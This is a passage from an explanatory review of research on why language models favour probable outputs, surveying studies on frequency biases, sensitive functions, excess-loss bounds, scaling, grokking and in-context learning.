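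Kobayashi and colleagues ran 5,000 passages through four sizes of GPT-2, with and without the bias. They averaged each model's predictions and measured how far the average diverged from the word frequencies in the training text (0 means a perfect match). They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human-written text better.

| GPT-2 size | Divergence with bias | Divergence without bias | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without bias |
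|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Removing the bias ruined the smallest model's predictions but barely affected those of the two largest. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger models predicted rare words in context about as precisely as common ones, while the smaller models were less accurate on rare words. That would support the view that the effect of output probability fades as models grow.

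But with the bias in place, all four sizes matched word frequencies equally well. The larger models hadn't lost the frequency information and may have stored it elsewhere. The predictions of any accurate model should average out to the true frequencies, so the match isn't a fault in itself. The trend with size didn't appear in BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39 in the smaller version and from 0.21 to 0.39 in the larger one.

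A prior should matter most when the evidence is weak, but a fixed bias can't vary with the evidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified components that can, called "token frequency neurons". These are units in the last layer that shift each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, the output also moved closer to overall token frequencies as the model became less certain of the next token, which is what one would expect from the Bayesian argument.

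To identify the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activity at its average value and measured how the model's loss changed. They then repeated the calculation while holding constant the part of the scores that tracks token frequency. If most of the change disappeared, the neuron had been affecting the loss mainly through that part. One neuron they examined closely brought the output nearer to token frequencies by making common tokens less probable and rare ones more probable. They inferred that the model, on average, was predicting common tokens even more often than their frequency warranted. This excess is more troubling than a match with token frequencies, since it could penalise unlikely answers even when the model has good evidence for them.

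Stolfo and colleagues also studied "entropy neurons", which change a model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. Entropy neurons should therefore affect sampled answers much more than greedy ones. The researchers found them in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they reported token frequency neurons only in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These sizes span too narrow a range to show what happens to token frequency neurons with scale.

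Word frequency can't account for the whole effect. It might help explain the advantage of *changed* over *chanted*, because *changed* is more common. But the low-probability sentences contain the same words as the medium-probability ones, so a component that tracks only the frequency of single tokens couldn't distinguish them. A network has to use the surrounding words to do that, which depends on the rest of the network as well as the last layer.

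### Whether some functions stay hard at any size

The missing premise, that e never reaches zero, would hold for a task that no transformer could learn to do without error. Transformers are the network design that nearly all large language models use. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer the most relevant theory in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, which considers functions that take a string of n bits and return a single value. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length.

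Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd, has an average sensitivity of n because flipping any bit changes the answer. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity of majority, which indicates whether more than half the bits are ones, grows in proportion to √n.

Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be fragile. If one nudges all its parameters by a tiny random amount, its outputs change substantially. For a function with two possible outputs, the average squared change is at least

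(average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width)

This holds in the limit of very long inputs, for networks that are wide enough relative to their depth. The first part is 1 at every input length n for parity, but 1/n for the first-bit function, which goes to zero as n grows.

Training has trouble finding such fragile solutions, and any slight departure from them ruins the answers on long enough inputs. Widening the network doesn't help, because it only shrinks the term that weakens the bound.

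Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, using ten random initialisations for each function and length. For parity, fragility rose steadily with length. For the functions that return the majority, the first bit or the average of the bits, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. The difficulty with parity disappeared when the transformer could write out the running parity after each bit, because each step then depended on only two values. Transformers trained this way weren't fragile even at lengths of around 300.

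A transformer can still compute parity. Hahn and Rofin note that Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed one that does, although ordinary training couldn't find that solution. The theorem also doesn't specify how long an input must be before the difficulty appears, so a larger network might handle every length that matters in practice. It covers only functions with a single output, and it applies to encoders, in which every position can use the whole input. Large language models are mostly decoders, in which each position can use only what came before. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders face the same limits.

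According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond bits and found that lower sensitivity also correlates with greater robustness and less fragile solutions for other kinds of function. This correlation doesn't show whether larger models overcome the difficulty.

The theory gives little reason to expect permanent errors on most of the tasks that McCoy and colleagues used. Each letter of the answer depends on one letter of the message in rot-13 and on one word in the acronym task, so both tasks are more like the first-bit function than like parity. Models read tokens rather than letters, which adds a step, but GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly in a separate test.

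Exact counting is at least as hard as parity, because a model that could count the ones in any string of bits could also determine whether the count was even. But McCoy and colleagues varied the length of the list instead, which the theorem doesn't cover. A task can also be permanently hard without showing much effect of output probability. If the only possible answers are *even* and *odd*, the prior barely favors one over the other. For the ciphers, the known limits of transformers don't imply a positive lower bound on e, so any such bound would have to come from what models learn in training.

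## What next-token training rewards when the correct answer is rare

Next-token training scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 13.8 for one in a million. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. Errors on unlikely answers could therefore survive because the text may contain the same errors, or because the errors may add so little to the average loss that training does little to remove them.

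### A perfect predictor of the training text

A predictor with the lowest possible average loss gives every token exactly the probability with which writers use that token in that context. Its loss still isn't zero, because a context like *she poured herself a cup of* can be followed by either *tea* or *coffee*. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, equates this unavoidable loss with the conditional entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the output remains once the input is known. Majumdar takes this entropy to be zero in arithmetic and formal proofs, where the input determines the output.

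Decoding rot-13 belongs in the same class. If an exact decoding followed every coded message in the training text, a perfect predictor would always give the correct answer a probability of 1, whether the message was word salad or news. It would therefore show no accuracy gap on any test made of messages that could appear in such text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model matching an error-free training distribution would make no errors, though they add that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

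Human text contains errors, and a perfect predictor would reproduce them as often as people make them. If 3% of the people who decoded *punagrq* in some sentence wrote *changed* instead of *chanted*, the predictor would give *changed* a probability of 3%. Greedy decoding would still produce *chanted* because it is the most common continuation.

Greedy decoding fails only where a wrong answer is commoner than the right one. That could easily happen with misspellings. Someone who types *teh* and then encodes it posts *gru*. The exact decoding is *teh*, but most people who write out the message would probably put *the*. A perfect predictor using greedy decoding would put *the* as well, and no increase in scale would change this, because *the* is an accurate prediction of what people write. (An experiment called Resisting Correction, covered later, tests models on copying odd text exactly.)

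Silent corrections probably explain little of GPT-4's gap on rot-13. A person who has decoded the letters *o*, *w* and *l* has little reason to write *own*, as GPT-4 did. People also decode rot-13 with software, which doesn't correct the text. So errors in the training text probably set a permanent minimum on the effect of answer probability for misspellings and near-misspellings, but not for most unlikely sentences. Kalai and colleagues note that models replicate factual errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions.

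### Outperforming the people a model imitates

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when an imitator can do better than everyone it learned from. In their setting, several experts answer questions and a model learns to predict the answers. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average probability the experts give it. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature changes this by concentrating the output on the answer with the most support, which amounts to a majority vote.

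Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, training networks with 50 million parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each network saw only games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the lower temperature helped a lot. If weak players blunder in different ways, a vote among them cancels the blunders out. The network trained on games up to 1500 did not play better than the people it learned from, and they suspect that those players' moves were too similar for a vote to help. In common positions, moves varied less in that set of games than in the other two.

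This matters for output probability because writers who err towards likely text tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of writers decode a word wrongly. If their mistakes are spread evenly over ten words, each wrong word gets 6% and the correct word is the most common, at 40%. If they all write the same likelier word, that word is the most common, at 60%. Picking the most common answer therefore protects less against this kind of error than against random slips, although it still gives the correct answer whenever more than half of writers get it right.

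Zhang and colleagues caution that they showed only the removal of errors and have no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates this "skill denoising" from skill selection and skill generalisation. Decoding a message that nobody has decoded before presumably requires some generalisation, which voting can't provide.

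### What a small excess loss guarantees

Real models fall short of the perfect predictor. Let d be a model's excess loss, which is its average loss per token minus the perfect predictor's. A short derivation from the definitions shows that a model with a small d can still get rare answers wrong.

If a set of deterministic answers makes up a share s of all tokens and the text always gives them correctly, a perfect predictor has zero loss on those tokens. The model's excess loss on each is therefore −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If greedy decoding gets a token wrong, some other token must be at least as probable, so q is at most one half and the excess loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

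Let r be the fraction of these tokens that greedy decoding gets wrong when the earlier part of the answer is correct. The errors alone add at least s × r × log 2 to the average. The excess loss can't be negative anywhere else, because no predictor beats the perfect one on average in any context. So the errors can't add more than d in total:

s × r × log 2 ≤ d, and therefore r ≤ d / (s × log 2)

The table gives this limit for d = 0.01, an invented but fairly demanding figure.

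| Share of all tokens (s) | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14% |
| 1 in 50 | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | no limit (the formula gives 1.4) |
| 1 in 100 million | no limit (the formula gives 1.4 million) |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula gives a useful bound only if the answers make up more than about 1.4% of all text. Decoded word salad must be far rarer than that. If it were one token in 100 million, a model could get every such token wrong and still have an excess loss well below 0.01. Errors in the text weaken the bound slightly. If writers gave the correct token only 97% of the time, a greedy error would add at least 0.56 to the excess loss on that token, instead of 0.69.

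Making models larger would not make the guarantee useful for very rare answers. To keep the error rate below 10% for answers that make up one token in 100 million, d would have to fall below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the excess loss of models trained with the best balance of size and data falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.34. At that rate, reducing d from 0.01 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 10²¹ times as many parameters.

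A model with d = 0.01 could still decode every message perfectly, even though the derivation doesn't guarantee it. But the direct incentive to do so is weak. If a model gets half of these answers wrong, with a loss of 0.69 on each, fixing all of them lowers its average loss by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. If it instead gave the correct token a probability of one in a million, the loss on each error would be 13.8 and the reduction would be 20 times larger, but almost any improvement in predicting common words would still lower the average loss more.

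### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of what models gain from scale. They start from the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when its size or training data grows. To explain this, they propose that a model's abilities consist of many separate units, called quanta, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. In their theory, models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so the chance that a prediction draws on the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1). If every quantum reduces loss by the same amount where it applies, the excess loss after n quanta is proportional to n^−α, so total loss falls smoothly even though the model acquires each quantum all at once.

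Network size and training data both limit n. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. A model also needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it, so the rarest quantum it can learn from D examples has a frequency of τ/D. For instance, with an invented τ of 1,000, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could learn skills that come up once in 10 billion tokens. Ten times as much text would extend this to once in 100 billion, provided the network had room.

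If each rare answer were its own quantum, a large enough model trained on enough text would learn any particular answer that occurs at all. But at every scale, some answers would still be too rare for the model to have learned. The accuracy gap on a fixed test would vanish, then reappear on a new test with rarer answers. The one-letter example led to the same pattern for a different reason, with failures moving to ever less probable words.

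The quanta a model hasn't learned can matter for a large share of its predictions. Michaud and colleagues estimated an α of about 0.083 from six sizes of Pythia. At that value, their formula implies that a model that has learned a million quanta would still lack the relevant one for about 30% of predictions, and a model that has learned a billion would lack it for about 17%.

Their clearest support comes from an artificial task. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each requiring the parity of its own set of three bits, and made some subtasks much more frequent than others. The networks learned subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly. A later paper, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), connects the learning of individual tokens to smooth scaling laws in modern language models.

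The 2023 evidence is weaker for language models. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions seemed to rely on the same parameters. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the theory, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss also improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump, so each prediction would have to draw on several quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they suspect that quanta may depend on one another.

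Models may also learn rare skills sooner than the quantization model implies. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time needed to learn the n-th skill can grow only in proportion to n, however rare that skill is.

### Why small models lose rare tasks

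Huang and colleagues give a more detailed account of what extra parameters do. In their theoretical model, a network of width N learns several tasks at once and has room for N features. Each feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. A narrow network therefore leaves out features for rare tasks, and for tasks that need many small features, even with unlimited data. A wider network has room for them.

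During training, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned a little each time the task returned, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it. A wide network has already nearly solved the common tasks, so training on them changes its parameters only slightly and overwrites less of what it learned from the rare task.

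They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with made-up tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. This is good evidence from actual language models that scale helps with rare tasks. But the experiment varied task frequency, and unlikely answers to a familiar task are a different case unless the network learns them as a separate task.

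### Whether larger models gain most on rare words

If larger models learn rarer patterns, the gains from size should be greatest on rare words. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, measured how well four model families, with sizes from 70 million to 66 billion parameters, predicted the words of stories, newspaper editorials and other texts. When they sorted the words into fifths by frequency, the larger models' advantage was greatest on the least frequent fifth.

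Pythia's saved copies show when the difference arose. Up to about step 256, models of every size mostly learned to predict frequent words, and size made little difference until around step 1,000. From step 2,000 the larger models predicted better, and by the end of training (step 143,000) their advantage was greatest on the rarest words. Oh and colleagues also limited the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The larger models' predictions worsened more, so they had been drawing more on distant words. Even with nine tokens, they still predicted rare words better than the small models did. In terms of Bayes' rule, larger models extract more evidence from the context, so their predictions depend less on the prior.

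Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, seems to contradict this, concluding that larger models improve mainly on the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up about three quarters of all text. The disagreement is mostly about what to count. The table gives some of Kim's results for models with the smallest vocabulary tested. Both loss columns use natural logarithms, and the rare words are the 20,000 rarest.

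| Parameters (without embeddings) | Training tokens | Average loss on all text | Average loss per rare word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 10 billion | 3.18 | 11.2 |
| 85 million | 30 billion | 2.99 | 10.2 |
| 450 million | 10 billion | 2.99 | 9.7 |

Increasing the parameters from 85 to 450 million cut the average loss by about 0.2 but the loss on each rare word by about 1.5, which made a typical rare word more than four times as probable. Frequent words still account for most of the total improvement because they occur so much more often. The per-word figure is the relevant one for output probability, and it agrees with Oh and colleagues. The larger model also did better on rare words than the smaller model trained on three times the data, even though the two had the same average loss. That comparison uses only two training set-ups, so it is suggestive at best.

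Larger models also seem to rely less on short word sequences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared Pythia's predictions for the next word of unfinished sentences with simple estimates based on counts of five-word sequences. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models generally agreed more with the words that people supplied, but the match was still far from close. Where about three quarters of people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only around 25%.

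Against this, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports that a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words and its similarity in meaning to the context could together explain up to 98% of the variation in word-level behaviour in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Depending on these properties isn't a fault when the task is to predict ordinary text, because a rare word usually is less likely to come next.

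The evidence about rare words is limited mainly because it comes from ordinary text, where the context seldom determines the next word, so a high loss on a rare word may be unavoidable. After a coded message, however, the correct word should have a probability near 1 even if it is rare. Larger models' gains on rare words make it more plausible that the accuracy gap shrinks with scale, but these measurements don't show how close to zero it would get.

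### Facts to memorise and answers to compute

Some rare answers stay out of reach however well a model learns. Kalai and colleagues analyse what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern connects the question to the answer. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps remain from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. (Many facts seen only once suggest that there are many more that the text has missed.) They prove that, with at least 99% probability,

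error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. They argue that next-token training keeps δ small. With an illustrative singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the error rate must be at least about 19% minus δ.

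More parameters can't lower this figure, since the information isn't in the text. More text helps only if it repeats facts that used to be rare, but new text also brings new facts that appear only once. This fits GPT-4's poor recall of the birthdays of rarely mentioned people.

Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's failure came from the model rather than a lack of information.

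Rot-13 clearly belongs with letter counting rather than with arbitrary facts. Almost every coded sentence is new, so if decodings were arbitrary facts, models would fail on nearly all of them, however probable the answer. But GPT-4 got half of the sentences with probable answers right. The bound for arbitrary facts therefore gives no reason to expect answer probability to have a lasting effect on ciphers, reversal or counting.

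A middle possibility is that a model memorises pieces. It could learn that *gur* stands for *the* and build up a dictionary of coded words, learning the many rare words last. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) shows that in 10 billion tokens of educational web text, 30 different tokens make up a third of the text. Another 49,059, or 97.5% of the vocabulary, make up the rarest third, so each of these appears on average about once in 147,000 tokens.

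Suppose that decoded rot-13 makes up one in 100 million tokens of the training text and has the same mix of words as the rest. An average token from the tail would then appear as a decoded answer about once in 15 trillion tokens. A model could hardly learn to decode such words one by one. But those 15 trillion tokens would include about 150,000 decoded tokens, enough for even the rarest letters to appear hundreds of times. A model that learned the 26 letter pairs could decode all the rare words without having seen any of them in code.

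### Learning rare answers together with common ones

The case for permanent neglect depends on models learning rare answers separately from common ones. The theories that support it mostly assume this separation. In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, each subtask has its own randomly chosen set of bits, so learning one helps little with another. In Huang and colleagues' theoretical model, tasks share no features. The excess-loss bound counts only errors on the rare answers and leaves out anything a model learns elsewhere.

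Training on likely answers might not teach a model the shared procedure well. If a rough decoding and the surrounding words already give *changed* a probability of 95%, decoding the letters perfectly reduces the loss by only about 0.05. On an unlikely word it might reduce the loss by several units, but unlikely words are rare. Training could therefore leave a model with a rough decoder that works on likely sentences and fails on incoherent strings of words, which is more or less how GPT-4 behaved.

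Still, rare words do seem to benefit from text in which they don't appear. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compares models trained on 10 million words with models trained on 100 million. On average, the models trained on more text were better at learning words that occurred the same number of times in both sets, which wouldn't happen if each word just needed a fixed number of its own examples. Michaud and colleagues themselves use addition to illustrate the limits of memorising, because memorising sums of large enough numbers is much less efficient than calculating them. The rarity of an answer matters much less if the model computes it with a procedure it also needs for common answers, because those answers help train the procedure.

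## The argument that larger models learn algorithms that work for any answer

The case for expecting the effect of output probability to fade has three premises:

1. Practice on common answers trains a rule that also produces rare ones.
2. With enough varied data, the rule fits the training text better than separate associations do, or takes up less of the network.
3. Once the model has learned the rule, the rule fixes the answer, however improbable that answer is as text.

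Premise 1 responds to the worry that rare answers contribute too little to the training loss to be worth learning. Premise 2 explains why training would arrive at the rule. Premise 3 doesn't follow from the other two, because even if a model contained a perfect rule, the probabilities it assigns to text could still override that rule.

### Decoding by letters or by words

A model could decode rot-13 with a letter rule, which pairs each of the 26 letters with its partner, or with a table that pairs whole coded words with their originals. Storing one letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits, so storing a partner for each of the 26 letters takes about 122 bits. Storing a seven-letter word takes about 33 bits. The letter rule also needs machinery to split tokens into letters and rejoin the decoded letters. Suppose this machinery takes another 100,000 bits, a figure invented for this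 example.

| Coded words covered | Bits for the word table | Bits for the letter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,300 | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 99,000 | about 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 1.6 million | about 100,000 |

The table takes less of the model's capacity than the rule if the training text contains only a few hundred coded words, but the rule takes less beyond about 3,000. That threshold is much lower if the model has already learned to spell words for other tasks.

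A rule that pairs each letter with its rot-13 counterpart works for any answer, but only at a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded well only at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, so it evidently had no procedure that worked reliably at every shift. It could still have had an exact set of letter pairs for each of those three shifts, which would be enough to remove the effect of output probability there. Its poor results on word salad at a shift of 13 are better evidence that it had no such rule, or didn't rely on it.

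### Learning to add after memorising the examples

The best-understood case of a network replacing memorised answers with a rule is modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, making 40,000 passes through the same examples. The networks soon got every training pair right but failed on the pairs they hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

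Nanda and colleagues then worked out how one of the networks did the sums. It represents the numbers a and b as angles on a circle, at five different frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. Each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and the αₖ are fixed weights. When c is the correct sum, every cosine is 1. For other values of c the cosines mostly disagree and partly cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else from the scores cut the loss by 70%.

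An answer c's score depends only on how far c is from the correct sum. If all five weights are 1, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2, whether the correct sum is 7 or 107. Similarly, a general algorithm for decoding ciphers would score the correct letter above the others by the same margin in a news sentence as in a jumble of unrelated words.

The network changed more gradually than its accuracy on unseen pairs suggested. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric procedure then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs changed little. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only when the memorised answers faded, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to training. Their networks never generalised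 without weight decay or some similar constraint. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and the networks improved on seen and unseen pairs together.

This is good evidence for premise 1, at least for unseen inputs. It can't test premise 3, because each of the 113 possible answers is the sum of exactly 113 pairs. All answers are therefore equally likely, and the network has no prior that could compete with the rule. Even on this simple task, the rule a network learns can depend on the training set-up. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, reviews earlier findings that different training settings produced different circuits.

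### Why a rule can displace memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay by comparing two circuits, meaning parts of a network that produce answers in a particular way. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the answer. The training loss has two parts:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½P²

P is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the weight decay. Raising the scores of correct answers lowers the prediction loss but usually requires larger parameters, which the second term penalises. A circuit is efficient if it gets high scores from small parameters. Training therefore strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the less efficient one.

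A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows. The rule's efficiency stays the same because it already covers the new examples. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, as the word table and the letter rule are at about 3,000 words. Above that size, the network should come to rely on the rule. This happens late in training because networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorise.

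Varma and colleagues tested these predictions mostly on the same modular addition task. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on randomly assigned answers, which no rule can produce. These networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores as the dataset grew, whereas networks that used the rule did not. They also continued training networks that had already learned the rule, using only some of the examples. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero, and this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. So a network can lose a rule if its later training data has too little variety.

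They also trained 200 networks on datasets close to the critical size. At least six reached only middling accuracy on unseen pairs, 83% in one case. Their theory allows for this because the less efficient circuit sometimes keeps some influence instead of disappearing. A language model might likewise end up with a correct rule and a competing tendency that both affect its output.

The account is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because networks sometimes generalise late without weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training exerts a similar pressure. A bigger problem for ciphers is that the account assumes a circuit either memorises or is fully general, whereas large models have many circuits of intermediate quality. A rough decoder that gets most letters right and relies on context for the rest would be one of these, and neither this theory nor the modular addition experiments show when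 training would replace it.

The same theory gives some reason to doubt premise 3. If the rule gives the correct token a lead of g in log-odds over a single rival, the loss is ln(1 + e^−g). Raising g from 10 to 11 lowers the loss by only about 0.00003, so even light weight decay would stop the lead from growing indefinitely. If the prior is simply added to the rule's score, a lead of 10 overcomes a prior that favors the rival by up to about 22,000 to 1, but a rarer answer would still lose. The rule determines every answer only if the model also reduces the influence of context when it decodes, as the model in the earlier illustration did by treating each letter in isolation.

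### How many tasks a network needs to see

The experiments on modular addition involve one task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, examined whether training on a limited number of tasks produces a network that can do new ones. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and has to predict

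y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then sees the correct y and moves on to another x with the same w, for up to 16 inputs. Predicting well requires working out w from the earlier pairs.

The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random and used only those in training, though with fresh inputs and noise each time. They then compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first is the best possible predictor for the training tasks. It averages the w's in the training set, giving more weight to those that account better for the pairs seen so far. The second is ridge regression, the best possible predictor when w could be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero. With X holding the earlier inputs, Y the earlier values of y and σ² the variance of the noise, its estimate is

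w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the new task is w = 2, every x is 1, and σ² is 0.25, the value used in the experiments. For simplicity, suppose each y happens to be exactly 2.

| Pairs seen | Estimate from the training tasks | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
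| 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

The first predictor can never reach 2, because its prior gives that value a probability of zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks closely matched the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, they moved towards ridge regression, much faster than the first predictor did. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, seeing more examples of each task made the networks more like the first predictor, while above it, more examples made them more like ridge regression, including on tasks they had never seen. This is surprising because ridge regression works for any task but has a higher training loss than the first predictor, so the networks were less accurate on their training tasks than they could have been.

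The threshold was small compared with the number of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of w to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length.

### The prior in ridge regression

Ridge regression also follows Bayes' rule, although the title calls this learning "non-Bayesian". Passing the threshold therefore replaced a narrow prior with a broader one. Under the broader prior, w is probably near zero, which is why the estimate after one pair is 1.60 and not 2. More pairs reduce the prior's influence but never remove it entirely.

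More importantly, the prior is over tasks, not output text. The equivalent for ciphers would be a prior over the possible shifts, so the experiment is more relevant to how common a task is than to how probable an answer is. A network that has learned to infer any shift from examples could still be biased towards probable sentences after inferring the shift. There are also only 25 possible shifts, few enough for a network to learn each one separately. The result gives some support to premises 1 and 2, because limited training produced a method that works well beyond the training examples. But it doesn't show that the method would be unaffected by how probable an answer is.

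Raventós and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings to language. Nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks, so it is hard to say whether the text is varied enough to exceed a threshold.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the two kinds of predictor into one formula. A memorising predictor treats the training tasks as the only possible ones. A generalising predictor assumes that a new task comes from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. They propose that a trained network behaves like a weighted average of the two, in which the log-odds of the memorising predictor's weight are

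η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the kind of task.

The first term is the advantage in fit, which grows with training. The second is the penalty for complexity, which is larger when there are more tasks to memorise. At the start the penalty dominates and the network generalises. If ΔL is positive, the first term eventually catches up and the network shifts to memorising, when

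N = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, halving ΔL would make this take four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task and on a game with urns. In the urn game, each task is an urn with its own mixture of balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The memorising predictor averages over the urns from training, while the generalising one counts the balls seen so far and adds a small fixed number to each count. The researchers fitted the formula's three constants to networks from 11 training runs, then used it to predict other networks' outputs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' outputs. Its rank correlation with the urn networks' outputs was 0.97, and it scored 0.92 on a measure of agreement in classification. That is impressive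 for three constants, though the researchers chose settings where two predictors account for nearly everything a network does.

Raventós and colleagues trained some networks for four times as long and found that those above the threshold still approached ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, argue that with very long training memorising keeps increasing even when there are many tasks, though very slowly, and they report this slow increase in their urn networks. They add that the shift could take practically forever if the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

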